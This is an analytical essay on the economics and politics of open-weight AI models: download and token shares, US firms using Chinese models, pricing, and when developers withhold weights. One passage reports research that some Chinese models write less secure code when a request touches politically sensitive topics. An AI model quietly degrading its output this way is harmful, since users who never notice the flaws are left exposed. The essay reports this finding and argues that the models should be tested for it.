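Alibaba's Qwen is far ahead in downloads. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a *China Daily* article on a Chinese trade body's website, gives the counts that Hugging Face published in August 2026 for the year so far. The last column of the table comes from the marketplace OpenRouter. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens.

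| Developer | Downloads from Hugging Face in 2026 | Derivative models on Hugging Face | Open-model tokens on OpenRouter, November 2024 to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2.045 billion | 151,448 | 5.59 trillion |
| Google | 418 million | 82,506 | 0.82 trillion |
| Meta | 227 million | About 58,000 | 3.96 trillion |

A derivative is a model made from an existing one. The figure for Meta is calculated from Hugging Face's statement that Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as Meta. By the end of November, Qwen had more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

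Alibaba's own totals are higher, at 3 billion downloads and over 300,000 derivatives, because they include other sites such as China's ModelScope. It is unclear whether the 3 billion is a six-month figure, as Fortune (2026) describes it, or a cumulative one, as CCPIT does.

Second place differs between the table's columns. Meta had about half of Google's downloads but almost five times its tokens. DeepSeek, which isn't in the table, processed 14.37 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, 2.6 times as many as Qwen. The columns cover different periods and also measure different things.

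In the OpenRouter records, Chinese open models' share of all tokens rose from a low of 1.2% in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. They averaged 13% over the whole year, and open models from other countries averaged 13.7%. Use jumped when developers released strong open models and stayed high afterwards, so people were probably doing more than trying them out.

Growth continued in 2026. In *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Zhang Weilan (2026) reports that Chinese models processed about half the tokens on OpenRouter in one week of August (34.25 trillion of 69 trillion), though the count may include closed models. RedMonk cites an estimate of 63% for business customers, up from 4.5% in early 2025.

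### What each count misses

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests a model's files. Software that fetches the same model every time it starts therefore raises the total without adding users, while a company that downloads a model once and uses it to serve millions of people adds only one download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) used a stricter measure and found 1.7 billion downloads for all models in the site's history. On the looser measure, Qwen alone had more downloads than that in the first months of 2026. Some of the difference is real growth, but the counting method must also account for part of it.

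Among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion for only 1%, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Qwen leads partly because it offers so many small models. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, five Qwen models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters had more downloads in December 2025 than all the models it tracked from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so their users need to rent little computing power from Alibaba Cloud. Moonshot's very large models account for few downloads, however much people use them.

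Derivatives often involve little new work. Many are compressed copies of a model or conversions to another file format. Most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were versions of Chinese ones, including some that chip companies had adapted for their own hardware. When AMD converts a Chinese model to run on its chips, this shows that customers want the model but doesn't make it more capable. Many other uploads attract almost no users, and 85.6% of models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads.

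The count of derivatives can also be too low. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face as saying that the third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed copies of other developers' models. Many of these copies are of Qwen, so Unsloth's total probably includes some models that descend from Qwen. The figures also leave out models that companies adapt but don't publish.

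Tokens are a better measure of use, because people generally pay for them. But OpenRouter's records cover only customers who chose a service that makes it easy to try many models. They leave out a bank that buys directly from OpenAI and a company that runs Qwen on its own servers, and they don't show which group is larger. Over half of the open-model use that Aubakirova and colleagues studied was role-play and storytelling, so it is weak evidence of what businesses do.

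A share of tokens is also very different from a share of spending. OpenRouter's users paid an average of $1.94 per million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and $0.39 for a version of DeepSeek's V3. If every closed model cost $1.94 and every open one $0.39, open models with 30% of the tokens would have 8% of the spending. Some of that 8% would go to outside hosts rather than the developers.

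### Three American companies that use Chinese models

In 2026, House committees investigating Chinese models looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026).

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told the committees that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, so Alibaba earned nothing directly from this use.

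DoorDash said the same about payments. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Running all 25 could have cost as little as $125,000 in total, so DoorDash uses a wide range of Chinese models but may not rely heavily on each one.

DoorDash's choice of models shows how an open release can hurt a leading developer without helping the one that released it. Quartz (2026) reports that DoorDash gave some of its simpler AI work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. DoorDash's research lab said that both K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 performed better and cost less than the Anthropic models it had used before. Anthropic may have lost some sales to K2.6, but Moonshot gained none. DoorDash also praised Fable 5, so it had not simply replaced an American supplier with a Chinese one.

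Anysphere built its main coding model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot and sold it under its own name. The public learned of Moonshot's part only after an independent developer identified the base model. It is unclear whether Anysphere paid Moonshot. A start-up that releases weights to become well known may therefore get no money from a company that uses them, and no credit until an outsider identifies the model.

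The three companies are not a representative sample of American business. The committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But the cases do show why public figures on sales and downloads can miss so much use. Airbnb's 120 million tasks a year would add nothing to Alibaba's revenue or OpenRouter's token count, and perhaps only a handful to download counts.

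### Did open models push down closed developers' prices?

In mid-2026, open models were much cheaper than the best closed ones. Z.ai charged $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, and Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5, even though GLM-5.2 did better on one test of web design. RedMonk estimates that Kimi K3 costs about half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, a model of similar ability.

Anthropic does not seem to have responded by cutting the list prices of its top models. In July 2026 it charged $25 per million output tokens for every version of Opus from 4.5 to 4.8, and twice that for its best model, according to 龙's article *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. But each version of Opus was presumably better than the last, so customers were getting more for the same price. Competition from free models may have been one reason Anthropic didn't charge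 more for the improvements.

Customers in 2025 didn't seem to care much about price. Aubakirova and colleagues compared models on OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price went with only about 0.5–0.7% more use. If that pattern held for larger price gaps, a model as cheap as GLM-5.2 would get just 12–17% more use than one as expensive as Fable 5. They conclude that "the market has not yet commoditized", because many customers will pay extra for better answers.

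However, this comparison doesn't separate the effects of price and quality. Cheap models are usually worse, which holds down their use, so we can't use the result to estimate how many customers would leave Anthropic if a free model were as good as Fable 5.

Customers also became more careful about AI spending in 2026. In June, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that about 60% of companies had limited it in some way. Many now send easy tasks to cheap models and save the expensive ones for difficult reasoning or important code. Open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June on Vercel, a platform for building and hosting web applications. A closed developer can lose sales this way even if it never changes its prices. But some of the easy work goes to closed developers' own small models, such as Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, which costs $5 per million output tokens, not much more than GLM-5.2.

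Any developer that released an open model to deprive the leaders of income has not succeeded so far. RedMonk describes the growth of Anthropic and OpenAI as "meteoric", but doubts they can sustain it while making a profit and fending off cheaper competitors.

Lower costs are an obvious explanation where the price of a given level of ability has fallen, since closed developers can find savings like those at Z.ai. But competition affects how much of a saving reaches customers. Suppose hosting companies sell an open-weight model for $8 per million tokens, and customers will pay $6 more for a closed model's better answers. The closed developer can charge up to $14. If cheaper computing lets the hosts cut their price to $5, the closed developer must cut its price to $11. Without the open-weight model, it could have kept its own savings as profit, unless another closed developer undercut it.

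OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another, so prices would probably have fallen somewhat even if nobody had published any weights. A good test would be whether closed developers cut a model's price more often soon after a free model matches it than at other times. Aubakirova and colleagues did not test this. Most likely, falling costs made lower prices possible and open models forced sellers to pass on more of the savings, especially for easy tasks, where a free model is good enough.

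### How hard is it to leave an open model?

Llama once came close to becoming the industry standard Meta wanted, but by August 2026, Qwen had 4.7 times as many derivatives on Hugging Face as Llama. The tools and experience people had built up around Llama weren't enough to keep them using it once better models appeared and Meta stopped updating it.

The lead among open models changed quickly on OpenRouter too. Two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of open-model tokens early in the study, but by late 2025 no single model had more than about a quarter. New models from Moonshot and MiniMax gained many users within weeks, which Aubakirova and colleagues take as a sign that switching is easy.

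Interconnects expects Qwen's lead in downloads to take years to undo. theCUBE Research thinks a family with models of every size is more likely to become a lasting standard, because users can move from a small model to a large one without switching families. Both could be right, particularly since existing software will keep downloading the models it already uses. But Llama also came in several sizes, so Alibaba will probably have to keep releasing good models to hold its position.

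Some users stay with a model for months. About 40% of the OpenRouter users who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still using it in the fifth month, and retention was similar for those who started with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. Llama 4 Maverick retained few users, whichever month they started. Aubakirova and colleagues argue that people stay with the first model that solves a problem for them. If so, developers keep customers by being at the frontier, which gives closed developers an advantage.

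This evidence may make open models look easier to abandon than they are. Someone who tries DeepSeek on OpenRouter, likes it and moves it to their own servers will look like a lost customer. Unusually, some DeepSeek users also left and came back a few months later, perhaps after trying the alternatives.

DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one Chinese model, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. A company under investigation has a reason to play down its dependence, and DoorDash is probably better at replacing software than a small firm would be. Even so, its estimate suggests that the difficulty of replacing a model depends on how deeply a company has built it into its systems. The same would be true of an American model, open or closed.

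Switching costs don't automatically give the developer power over its users, either. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee warn that a model which is cheap to adopt can become "costly to depend on", and they point to new licences that make some large users negotiate. But a company that has the weights can also refuse to upgrade. Suppose replacing a model would cost a company $2 million, and a new version of the same model would be worth $500,000 to it:

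- If the model is closed, the developer can threaten to withdraw the old version. It can then charge up to $2 million extra before the company would rather switch to an equally good rival.
- If the model is open, the company can keep running its old copy. The developer can charge at most $500,000, because the new version isn't worth more than that.

Open weights protect a company less when models improve quickly. If the new version were worth $3 million, the company would pay up to $2 million for it in either case. A company that fell behind its competitors by keeping an old model would be in this position. So open weights protect better against a sudden cut-off than against a gradual rise in prices.

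The original developer of an open-weight model often has no direct contact with its users. Hugging Face (2026) found that the share of downloads going to models from independent developers, many of whom compress or adapt other people's work, rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Someone who downloads a compressed version of Qwen from one of these developers may not know or care that Alibaba made the original.

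### Do users become more sympathetic to China?

The House committees found that price, performance and flexibility draw American businesses to Chinese models. These reasons would apply equally to models from another country, such as Canada.

People can use Chinese open models without approving of China, though China's supporters sometimes treat use as approval. Zhang Weilan describes a letter in which nearly 200 Silicon Valley start-ups opposed limits on American companies' use of these models. The Chinese economist Liu Gang told Zhang that moves like this were a "vote of confidence" in China's open-source AI. But a ban would have raised the start-ups' costs, which is reason enough to sign. Zhang cites no survey of what users of Chinese models think of China. To show that the models win sympathy, researchers would have to survey people before and after they adopted one, and compare them with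 similar people who chose something else.

The letter does suggest that China can gain influence without winning sympathy, because businesses that save money by using its models will lobby to keep them legal. After the White House floated a ban in July 2026, hundreds of companies objected. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington then "debated a ban and declined it". How much the lobbying mattered is unclear, and many of the companies had their own open models or chips to defend. Their campaign also helped China only on the question of whether Americans may use its models, not on chip exports, which the United States continued to restrict.

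The wide use of Chinese models has also made some American politicians more hostile and given Congress more reason to investigate the models. The committees reported that a Chinese military tender in July had required the use of DeepSeek for a cyber training facility, and that large American companies were also using some of the model families in Chinese military projects. In response, the committees recommended limits on the use of Chinese models.

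The models may affect users in ways unrelated to opinion. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to research the committees cite, some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions a politically sensitive topic. The flawed code could harm users who never notice it, which is a good reason to test the models, but it doesn't show that they change anyone's politics.

Countries with less reason to fear China are also cautious. Kotasthane and colleagues, writing for an Indian think tank, recommend that India use cheap Chinese models but avoid depending on either Chinese or American technology. They want it to use models from several countries and develop its own skills in applications, industrial data and fine-tuning. If India followed this advice, Chinese developers could have many Indian users but little leverage over them.

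## Do developers stop releasing weights as their models become more valuable?

Customers spend far more on AI models than they did when DeepSeek released R1, so a developer that publishes a strong model now gives up more income. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they think Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that lifted Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion. In the break-even formula, a bigger market raises N × p, so a developer should stop publishing at a smaller lead.

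A developer may also keep a strong model closed because it could use the model to design the next one and doesn't want competitors to do the same. This reason applies even if no customers pay for access.

### The value of being the only user

Suppose a company's model can write training code, run experiments and check the results. If no competitor has a model as good, the company may finish its next model months before they do. If it publishes the weights, competitors can run the same experiments, and much of the head start disappears. Let S be the value of that head start. Opening now pays if

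B − D − S > N × p × L

A developer can keep using a model it has published, so S includes only the advantage of being the sole user. D still includes the other harm that rivals can do with the weights.

In the earlier illustration, B was $300 million and each point of lead over the best free model was worth $100 million a year in sales. With D at $100 million, S changes the result as follows:

| Value of exclusive use (S) | Break-even lead |
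|---|---|
| 0 | 2 points |
| $50 million | 1.5 points |
| $150 million | Half a point |
| $200 million | None: any lead is a reason to stay closed |

Selling access gives away part of a developer's head start, because rivals can pay to use the model in their own research. Suppose the head start is worth $400 million if the developer keeps the model secret, but only $150 million if it sells access. With a 2-point lead, sales add $200 million, for a total of $350 million, so the developer does better by keeping the model secret. With a 3-point lead, sales add $300 million, for a total of $450 million, so it does better by selling access. Publishing the weights is worth $200 million in either case, less than both alternatives.

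The price of access depends on a model's lead over the best free one, because that is what customers compare it with. S also depends on a lead, but over everything competitors have, including their closed models, because a head start in research requires being ahead of all of it. Kimi K3 was better than any free model in July 2026, but it gave Moonshot no head start over Anthropic, which already had a stronger model. At most it could have helped Moonshot against other followers. A model that is no better than the free ones gives no head start, so the table, which treats S as fixed, exaggerates the effect of S on developers with tiny leads.

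### The case for keeping strong models closed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that a developer can profit from being the only one to have an idea, even briefly. He was writing before today's language models, and mostly about publishing code and research findings. Copying a published finding takes time and effort, so its originator keeps some advantage.

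Weights offer much less of this protection. A competitor with enough chips can download a model and run it the same week, without understanding how its developer made it. Publishing the weights therefore gives up more of S than publishing a paper does.

Bostrom also expected openness to make the race to build advanced AI closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data. A developer with a good model but few chips could then lose a lot by sharing it, because a richer competitor could run more copies. Bostrom was concerned about safety, since a leader in a close race can't pause to make its system safe without losing the lead. But a company that cared only about winning would also have reason to keep its lead large.

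S depends on how much research AI can do. If a model saves engineers an hour a day, S is modest. If it does most of the research, each generation helps build the next one sooner, and a head start of a few months could grow. Some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers as early as 2027, while others don't expect it for a decade or more. A developer that believes the earlier forecasts has a reason to stop releasing weights before its accounts show any benefit from exclusive use. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek may face this choice soon, since he told investors that he wants his next model to help build the one after it.

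A developer can make some of the gains from exclusive possession of a model and still release its weights. Bostrom mentions trading on private knowledge that a new technology works. A developer that expects its next model to push down chip stocks, as R1 did, could in principle bet against those stocks before the launch. It would need to keep the model secret only until the release, and would then want as many people as possible to hear about it.

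### Why followers may gain less from exclusive use

Research with AI takes a lot of computing power, both to run many copies of the model and to test the ideas they produce. Liang put China's total computing power at 5% of America's. Suppose exclusive use of a strong model would be worth $1 billion a year to a leading American developer, and a Chinese follower has 5% as much computing power. If the value is proportional to computing power, S is $50 million for the follower, and it should still publish any model with a lead of less than 1.5 points.

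But the value may not be proportional to computing power. A developer with few chips would test its most promising ideas first, and the leader's extra chips would go to less promising ones. If the value rose only with the square root of computing power, the follower's S would be about $224 million, which is enough to rule out publishing. So the shortage of chips weakens the case for closure only if research needs computing power at large scale, and nobody outside the laboratories has good data on whether it does.

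Competition among followers also shortens any head start. Suppose exclusive use is worth $50 million a month. S is then $150 million if a competitor matches the model after three months, and $200 million if it takes four. In the spring of 2026, competitors matched one another within days. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek released the three leading open models in a single week of April, with scores within two points of one another. If any of the three had kept its weights private, it would have gained almost no head start over the other two.

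Followers also need customers, because faster research doesn't bring in money for this year's salaries. This is a good reason to offer a model to the public, but not by itself a reason to publish the weights, since a closed model can have customers too. The need for customers favours publishing weights only if a company would otherwise struggle to attract attention. Moonshot was in that position in the United States, where it was almost unknown until programmers began using its models.

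### How close did Kimi K3.1 Pro come?

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. On its Kimi product site, the company describes the model as a version of K3 that used much more computing for post-training, the stage in which a developer trains a finished base model on particular tasks. Moonshot offered the model through its apps and API immediately and promised the full weights by 4 November.

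Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines their results into a single Intelligence Index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported a launch score of 55, the closest that an open-weight model, or one about to become open, had come to the frontier at that level. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests and published new scores:

| Model | Old tests, 23 October | New tests, 27 October |
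|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 55 | 46 |

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was second only to Opus 5.5 on the old tests, but 12 points behind it on the new ones. The model was the same, so the difference comes from what the tests measure. K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents. But it scored 34% on scientific research tasks, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and 37% on a set of very hard expert questions, against 68% for Opus 5.5. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test with secret tasks, no open model scored above 28%, while Opus 5.5 scored 46%.

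The new index is probably the better guide. About 60% of it comes from tests whose questions or answers are private, so developers can't train for them directly. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of older results, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose mistakes can lower the scores and so overstate the gap. Such mistakes can't explain K3.1 Pro's result, because only Moonshot had the weights in October.

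Frontier models were scoring higher by November. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's newest model a score of 65, 19 points above K3.1 Pro's October score. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60.

Measured in time, the gap looks smaller. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its estimates of how far open models trail closed ones:

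- about three months in October 2025
- four months in May 2026
- six to seven months in October 2026, but for cybersecurity skills only

EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match an earlier closed American model on a separate index of long-term progress. The gap in points can grow even if the lag stays at three or four months, because the leaders gain more points per month when progress speeds up.

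### Why did Moonshot publish it anyway?

Moonshot released the weights of one of the world's top-ranked models, which does not fit the simplest argument for closure, that developers publish while they are behind and stop when they catch up. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot said in 2024 that opening a leading model would probably be unreasonable. In October 2026 the company's model ranked second in the world on the best-known index, ahead of anything from OpenAI or Google, and Moonshot had already promised to release the weights. TechNode confirmed on 5 November that they were out.

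Moonshot's promise to release the weights counts against the simple rule even if the new tests are right and K3.1 Pro was well behind. Moonshot made the decision based on what it believed at the time, and in its own published results K3.1 Pro matched or approached the strongest closed models. Moonshot may have known of weaknesses that those results didn't show. Still, a company that planned to close its models once they reached the frontier would have had good reason to wait for more evidence before promising the weights.

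The release also fits poorly with the break-even formula. K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new tests, while the best models already available to download, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32. In the illustration, a 14-point lead over the best free model would be worth $1.4 billion a year, far more than any benefit from openness that we have considered.

Closed competitors explain much of this. According to Willison, K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 on the new tests. A customer who wants more than the free models offer can therefore get a better model than K3.1 Pro for the same price per token. As in the earlier leader-and-follower example, Moonshot can charge for only part of its lead. K3.1 Pro is much better than K3 but costs a third less, which isn't what we would expect from a company with growing power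 over its customers.

Moonshot also lost little by giving up exclusive use of K3.1 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic did not need it because they had stronger models for research, particularly scientific research. Other Chinese developers could benefit from it, but Moonshot apparently judged that gaining customers and publicity was worth more than holding those developers back. Publicity was unusually valuable because Moonshot was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong in early 2027.

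This evidence doesn't show what Moonshot would do if it had the best model in the world. The closed rivals that now limit its prices would be behind it, and its head start in research would be over every other developer.

### Meta and Alibaba closed weaker models

Meta and Alibaba have kept their newest flagships closed, although neither leads the frontier. The scores in the table come from the September version of the Artificial Analysis index, on which the two leading models scored 53 points each.

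| | Meta | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Best model on the index in September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3, 48 points | Qwen3.8, 40 points |
| Position among free models | Ahead of them | Behind three of them |
| Decision on that model | Closed, though Meta opened the older 1.2 | Open |
| Next flagship | Muse Wonder, closed | Qwen4-Max, closed |

The September scores fit the break-even formula. Meta led the free models and charged for access, while Alibaba had no lead and gave its model away. The next flagships fit it less well. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro beat Muse Wonder on the old index. In Alibaba's own charts for Terminal-Bench 4.0, Qwen4-Max scored almost 19 points below K3.1 Pro, which was free to download by then.

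Moonshot thus published the strongest of the three models, the reverse of what the simple rule predicts. A developer's decision to release weights seems to depend more on whether it has other sources of customers than on how close it is to the frontier. Meta has billions of users and Alibaba has the largest cloud business in China, so each can sell to its existing users even if its model isn't the best available. Each can also use older or smaller open models to attract developers. Moonshot sells almost nothing except its models, so it needs people to notice its best one.

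Exclusive use doesn't explain these closures well either. Meta and Alibaba sell access to Muse Wonder and Qwen4-Max, so any competitor can pay to use them for research. Closing the weights still stops competitors from retraining the models or running them cheaply on their own chips, so S may have played some part. But if the companies had mainly wanted a head start in research, we would expect them to have withheld the models from competitors, or at least delayed sales. Income from access is the simpler explanation. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, and this comparison would miss any model that a developer uses only in secret.

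### Releasing less, or releasing later

A developer can publish a small model and sell access to a large one, as Google does with Gemma and Gemini. Suppose publishing the small model is worth $100 million after losses to rivals, and takes no sales from the large one. A company with a 1-point lead would then gain $200 million either by opening the large model or by publishing the small one and selling access to the large one for $100 million. With a bigger lead, it should keep the large model closed. If it couldn't release a small model, the break-even lead would be 2 points. Small open models can therefore make large open models rarer, and the number of open releases may rise even as developers close their best models.

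Releasing only a small model also protects exclusive use, provided the model is too weak for serious research. A revenue-sharing licence can recover some income from companies that sell access, because their sales are public. But it doesn't protect exclusive use, because a competitor can download the weights and use them for its own research in private. Under Moonshot's K3 licence, a company that doesn't host models for others also pays nothing for internal use.

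Developers can also hold back some of a model's abilities. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot reduced the model's skill at writing working software attacks before publishing the weights. Kotasthane and colleagues point out that a developer could similarly limit a release for commercial reasons, publishing the weights of a model that reasons well but keeping back the parts that let it read images or use tools.

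Delaying the release of weights is the mildest restriction. When Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026, it promised the weights for 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that until then outside developers couldn't inspect, modify or run the model themselves. For K3.1 Pro, the promised wait was twelve days. In both cases Moonshot got much of the publicity for an open model while it was still the only company selling access to it.

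Delaying the release of a model's weights can make sense because the model's lead shrinks over time. If the lead stayed the same all year, whichever of releasing or withholding the weights earned more in January would also earn more in June, so the developer should release them at once or never. Suppose instead that a model leads the best free one by 5 points for three months and by 1 point for the rest of the year, and that releasing its weights is worth $50 million a quarter whenever the developer does it.

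| Policy | First three months | Other nine months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at once | $50 million | $150 million | $200 million |
| Closed all year | $125 million | $75 million | $200 million |
| Closed for three months, then open | $125 million | $150 million | $275 million |

The table leaves out S, which would favour a longer delay. Moonshot's waits of eleven or twelve days can't protect much of a research head start, since building a new model takes months, but they make sense as a way to collect sales and subscribers at launch. Meta waited six months after the closed launch of Muse Spark to release its weights. That was long enough to protect both sales and research, and Meta released the weights only after it had a better model.

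A follower can't wait that long as easily. If its model is four months behind the frontier at launch and it holds back the weights for another six, the model will be about ten months behind when the weights come out. Another follower may have released something better by then, and the delayed release would attract few users and little publicity. Competition among open developers therefore limits how long each can delay. If several of them adopted longer delays together, each would lose less by waiting.

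### Will China restrict releases from 2028?

Developers could also change course together if their government told them to. Kotasthane and colleagues, who write for the Indian think tank Takshashila, expect China to begin restricting foreigners' access to its best open models in late 2028. They argue that Beijing would first wait for three changes:

| Threshold | What has to happen | Progress by August 2026 |
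|---|---|---|
| Domestic consolidation | Hundreds of developers shrink to between five and eight large ones, which Beijing could coordinate | Under way |
| Ecosystem lock-in | Foreign users depend on Chinese cloud services so heavily that they would pay rather than leave | Early, with 12 to 18 months still needed |
| Commoditisation saturation | American developers can no longer charge much extra, and other countries' open models would keep prices down without China's help | Not reached, and the hardest to date |

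They don't expect China to ban open-weight releases outright. It might instead make developers sell a model for six months before releasing the weights, or require a commercial licence to use the strongest models abroad. It might also reserve technical help and computing power for friendly countries.

Consolidation may matter less than they think. China has hundreds of models, but only a handful of companies make models that worry American competitors. Beijing could restrict those few companies without waiting for the rest to fail. American export controls may speed up consolidation anyway, because they raise the cost of training and weaker companies run out of money first.

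The second threshold is harder to reach than the timetable suggests. Someone who runs Qwen on Amazon's servers doesn't depend on Alibaba Cloud, and Airbnb uses Qwen without paying Alibaba anything. Kotasthane and colleagues concede that derivative models and growing cloud revenue don't amount to lock-in. Open weights help Chinese models spread abroad, but they also let users run those models on other clouds, so foreign dependence on Chinese clouds may not be much greater in 18 months than it is now.

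Crossing the third threshold means China loses little by restricting its models, but it probably also removes most of the leverage that restrictions are supposed to bring. Kotasthane and colleagues say this leverage depends on the "compensation delay", the time other countries need to replace China's models. A delay of 12 to 18 months lets China bargain with countries that rely on its technology, but if the delay is only a few months, users switch and China loses its position without gaining anything. Once other countries' open models can keep prices down without China, those countries can probably replace Chinese models quickly too.

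The delay could be short even today, because American companies already have closed models better than Kimi and wouldn't have to train a replacement. Meta could publish the weights of Muse Wonder in a day if it wanted the users that China had cut off. China's leverage would therefore depend on American companies keeping their models closed, and a shortage of free models would give at least one of them a better reason to publish.

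Kotasthane and colleagues offer a counterexample of their own. China dominates the market for solar panels and has never restricted their export, because its manufacturers profit from selling as many as possible. Alibaba similarly needs people to use its models so it can sell them cloud services. They reply that models differ from panels because users need updates and support, which can make them more dependent over time. But an old copy of Qwen still works without updates, just as an old panel does.

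Their date of late 2028 is a judgement, and they give no probability for it. The second threshold, twelve to eighteen months from August 2026, would come by early 2028 at the latest. That leaves less than a year for the third, the one they are least sure about. If Beijing waits for all three, late 2028 looks early. Beijing could also act sooner for security reasons, which the thresholds don't cover.

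Companies may close their models before Beijing asks them to. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November 2026, when, by Takshashila's account, only the first threshold was close to being met. It withheld them from Chinese users as well as foreign ones, which suggests a commercial decision rather than an export restriction. An export restriction would more likely give Chinese companies the weights first, and it would work only until one of them leaked a copy.

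## Do developers hold back weights as models become more dangerous?

Zuckerberg warned in 2025 that safety might limit what Meta could release openly, and several developers have since given safety as a reason to withhold or delay weights. But a developer that gives up sales bears the loss itself, while the harm from misuse can fall on others. If a criminal uses Moonshot's Kimi model to break into a bank, the bank and its customers bear the loss, and Moonshot may never hear of it.

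### Who pays for misuse?

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. To add it to the break-even formula, let H be the extra harm that publishing the weights does to other people in a year, compared with selling access to the same model. Let r be the share of H that comes back to the developer. Opening then pays if

B − D − S − r × H > N × p × L

In the earlier illustration, B was $300 million and each point of lead was worth $100 million. With D and S at zero, a developer with a 1-point lead gains $200 million by releasing its weights. Suppose the release would also do $1 billion of harm. If the developer bears 2% of that harm, its gain falls to $180 million and it still publishes. It would hold the weights back only if it bore more than 20%.

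Developers also ignore many of the benefits to outsiders. If the free model saves its users $1.5 billion a year, the release does more good than harm, and a developer that had to pay the full $1 billion would be wrong to withhold it. So the formula doesn't show that developers publish too much, but it does suggest that when r is small, their decisions will barely change as their models become more dangerous.

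Liability probably makes r only slightly larger. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which excludes the developer's liability. A bank customer harmed by an attack may not be bound by a licence they never accepted, but they would still have to prove which model the attacker used and that the attack would have failed without it. Open release makes misuse harder to prove as well as harder to stop, because the developer has no records of what people ask a model running on their own computers, while a company that sells access does.

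A developer could also lose customers, though a company that buys coding help from Z.ai has little reason to leave just because someone used the same model to attack a bank in another country. Governments are more likely to react. The House committees cited the South Korean bank breaches in a report that recommends limits on Chinese models. Such limits would hurt Alibaba and Moonshot as much as the developer whose model the attacker used. Each developer therefore bears only part of the political consequences of its own carelessness and has too little reason to protect the others.

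Attacks on the developer's own country could do the most to change the decision to release weights, because anyone can turn a published Chinese model against Chinese companies too. Webster thinks it "entirely possible" that cyber threats to Chinese interests will push Beijing towards controlling open models. He considers this a likelier trigger than dissidents using the models, since China already watches its internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. In August 2026, he saw no sign that Beijing had reached that point, and cited a British and American assessment that Chinese models were well behind in hacking. Soon afterwards, Z.ai published a model that was much better at it.

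### What the tests found

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote the assessment that Webster cited. They published it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. They gave K3 two main tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

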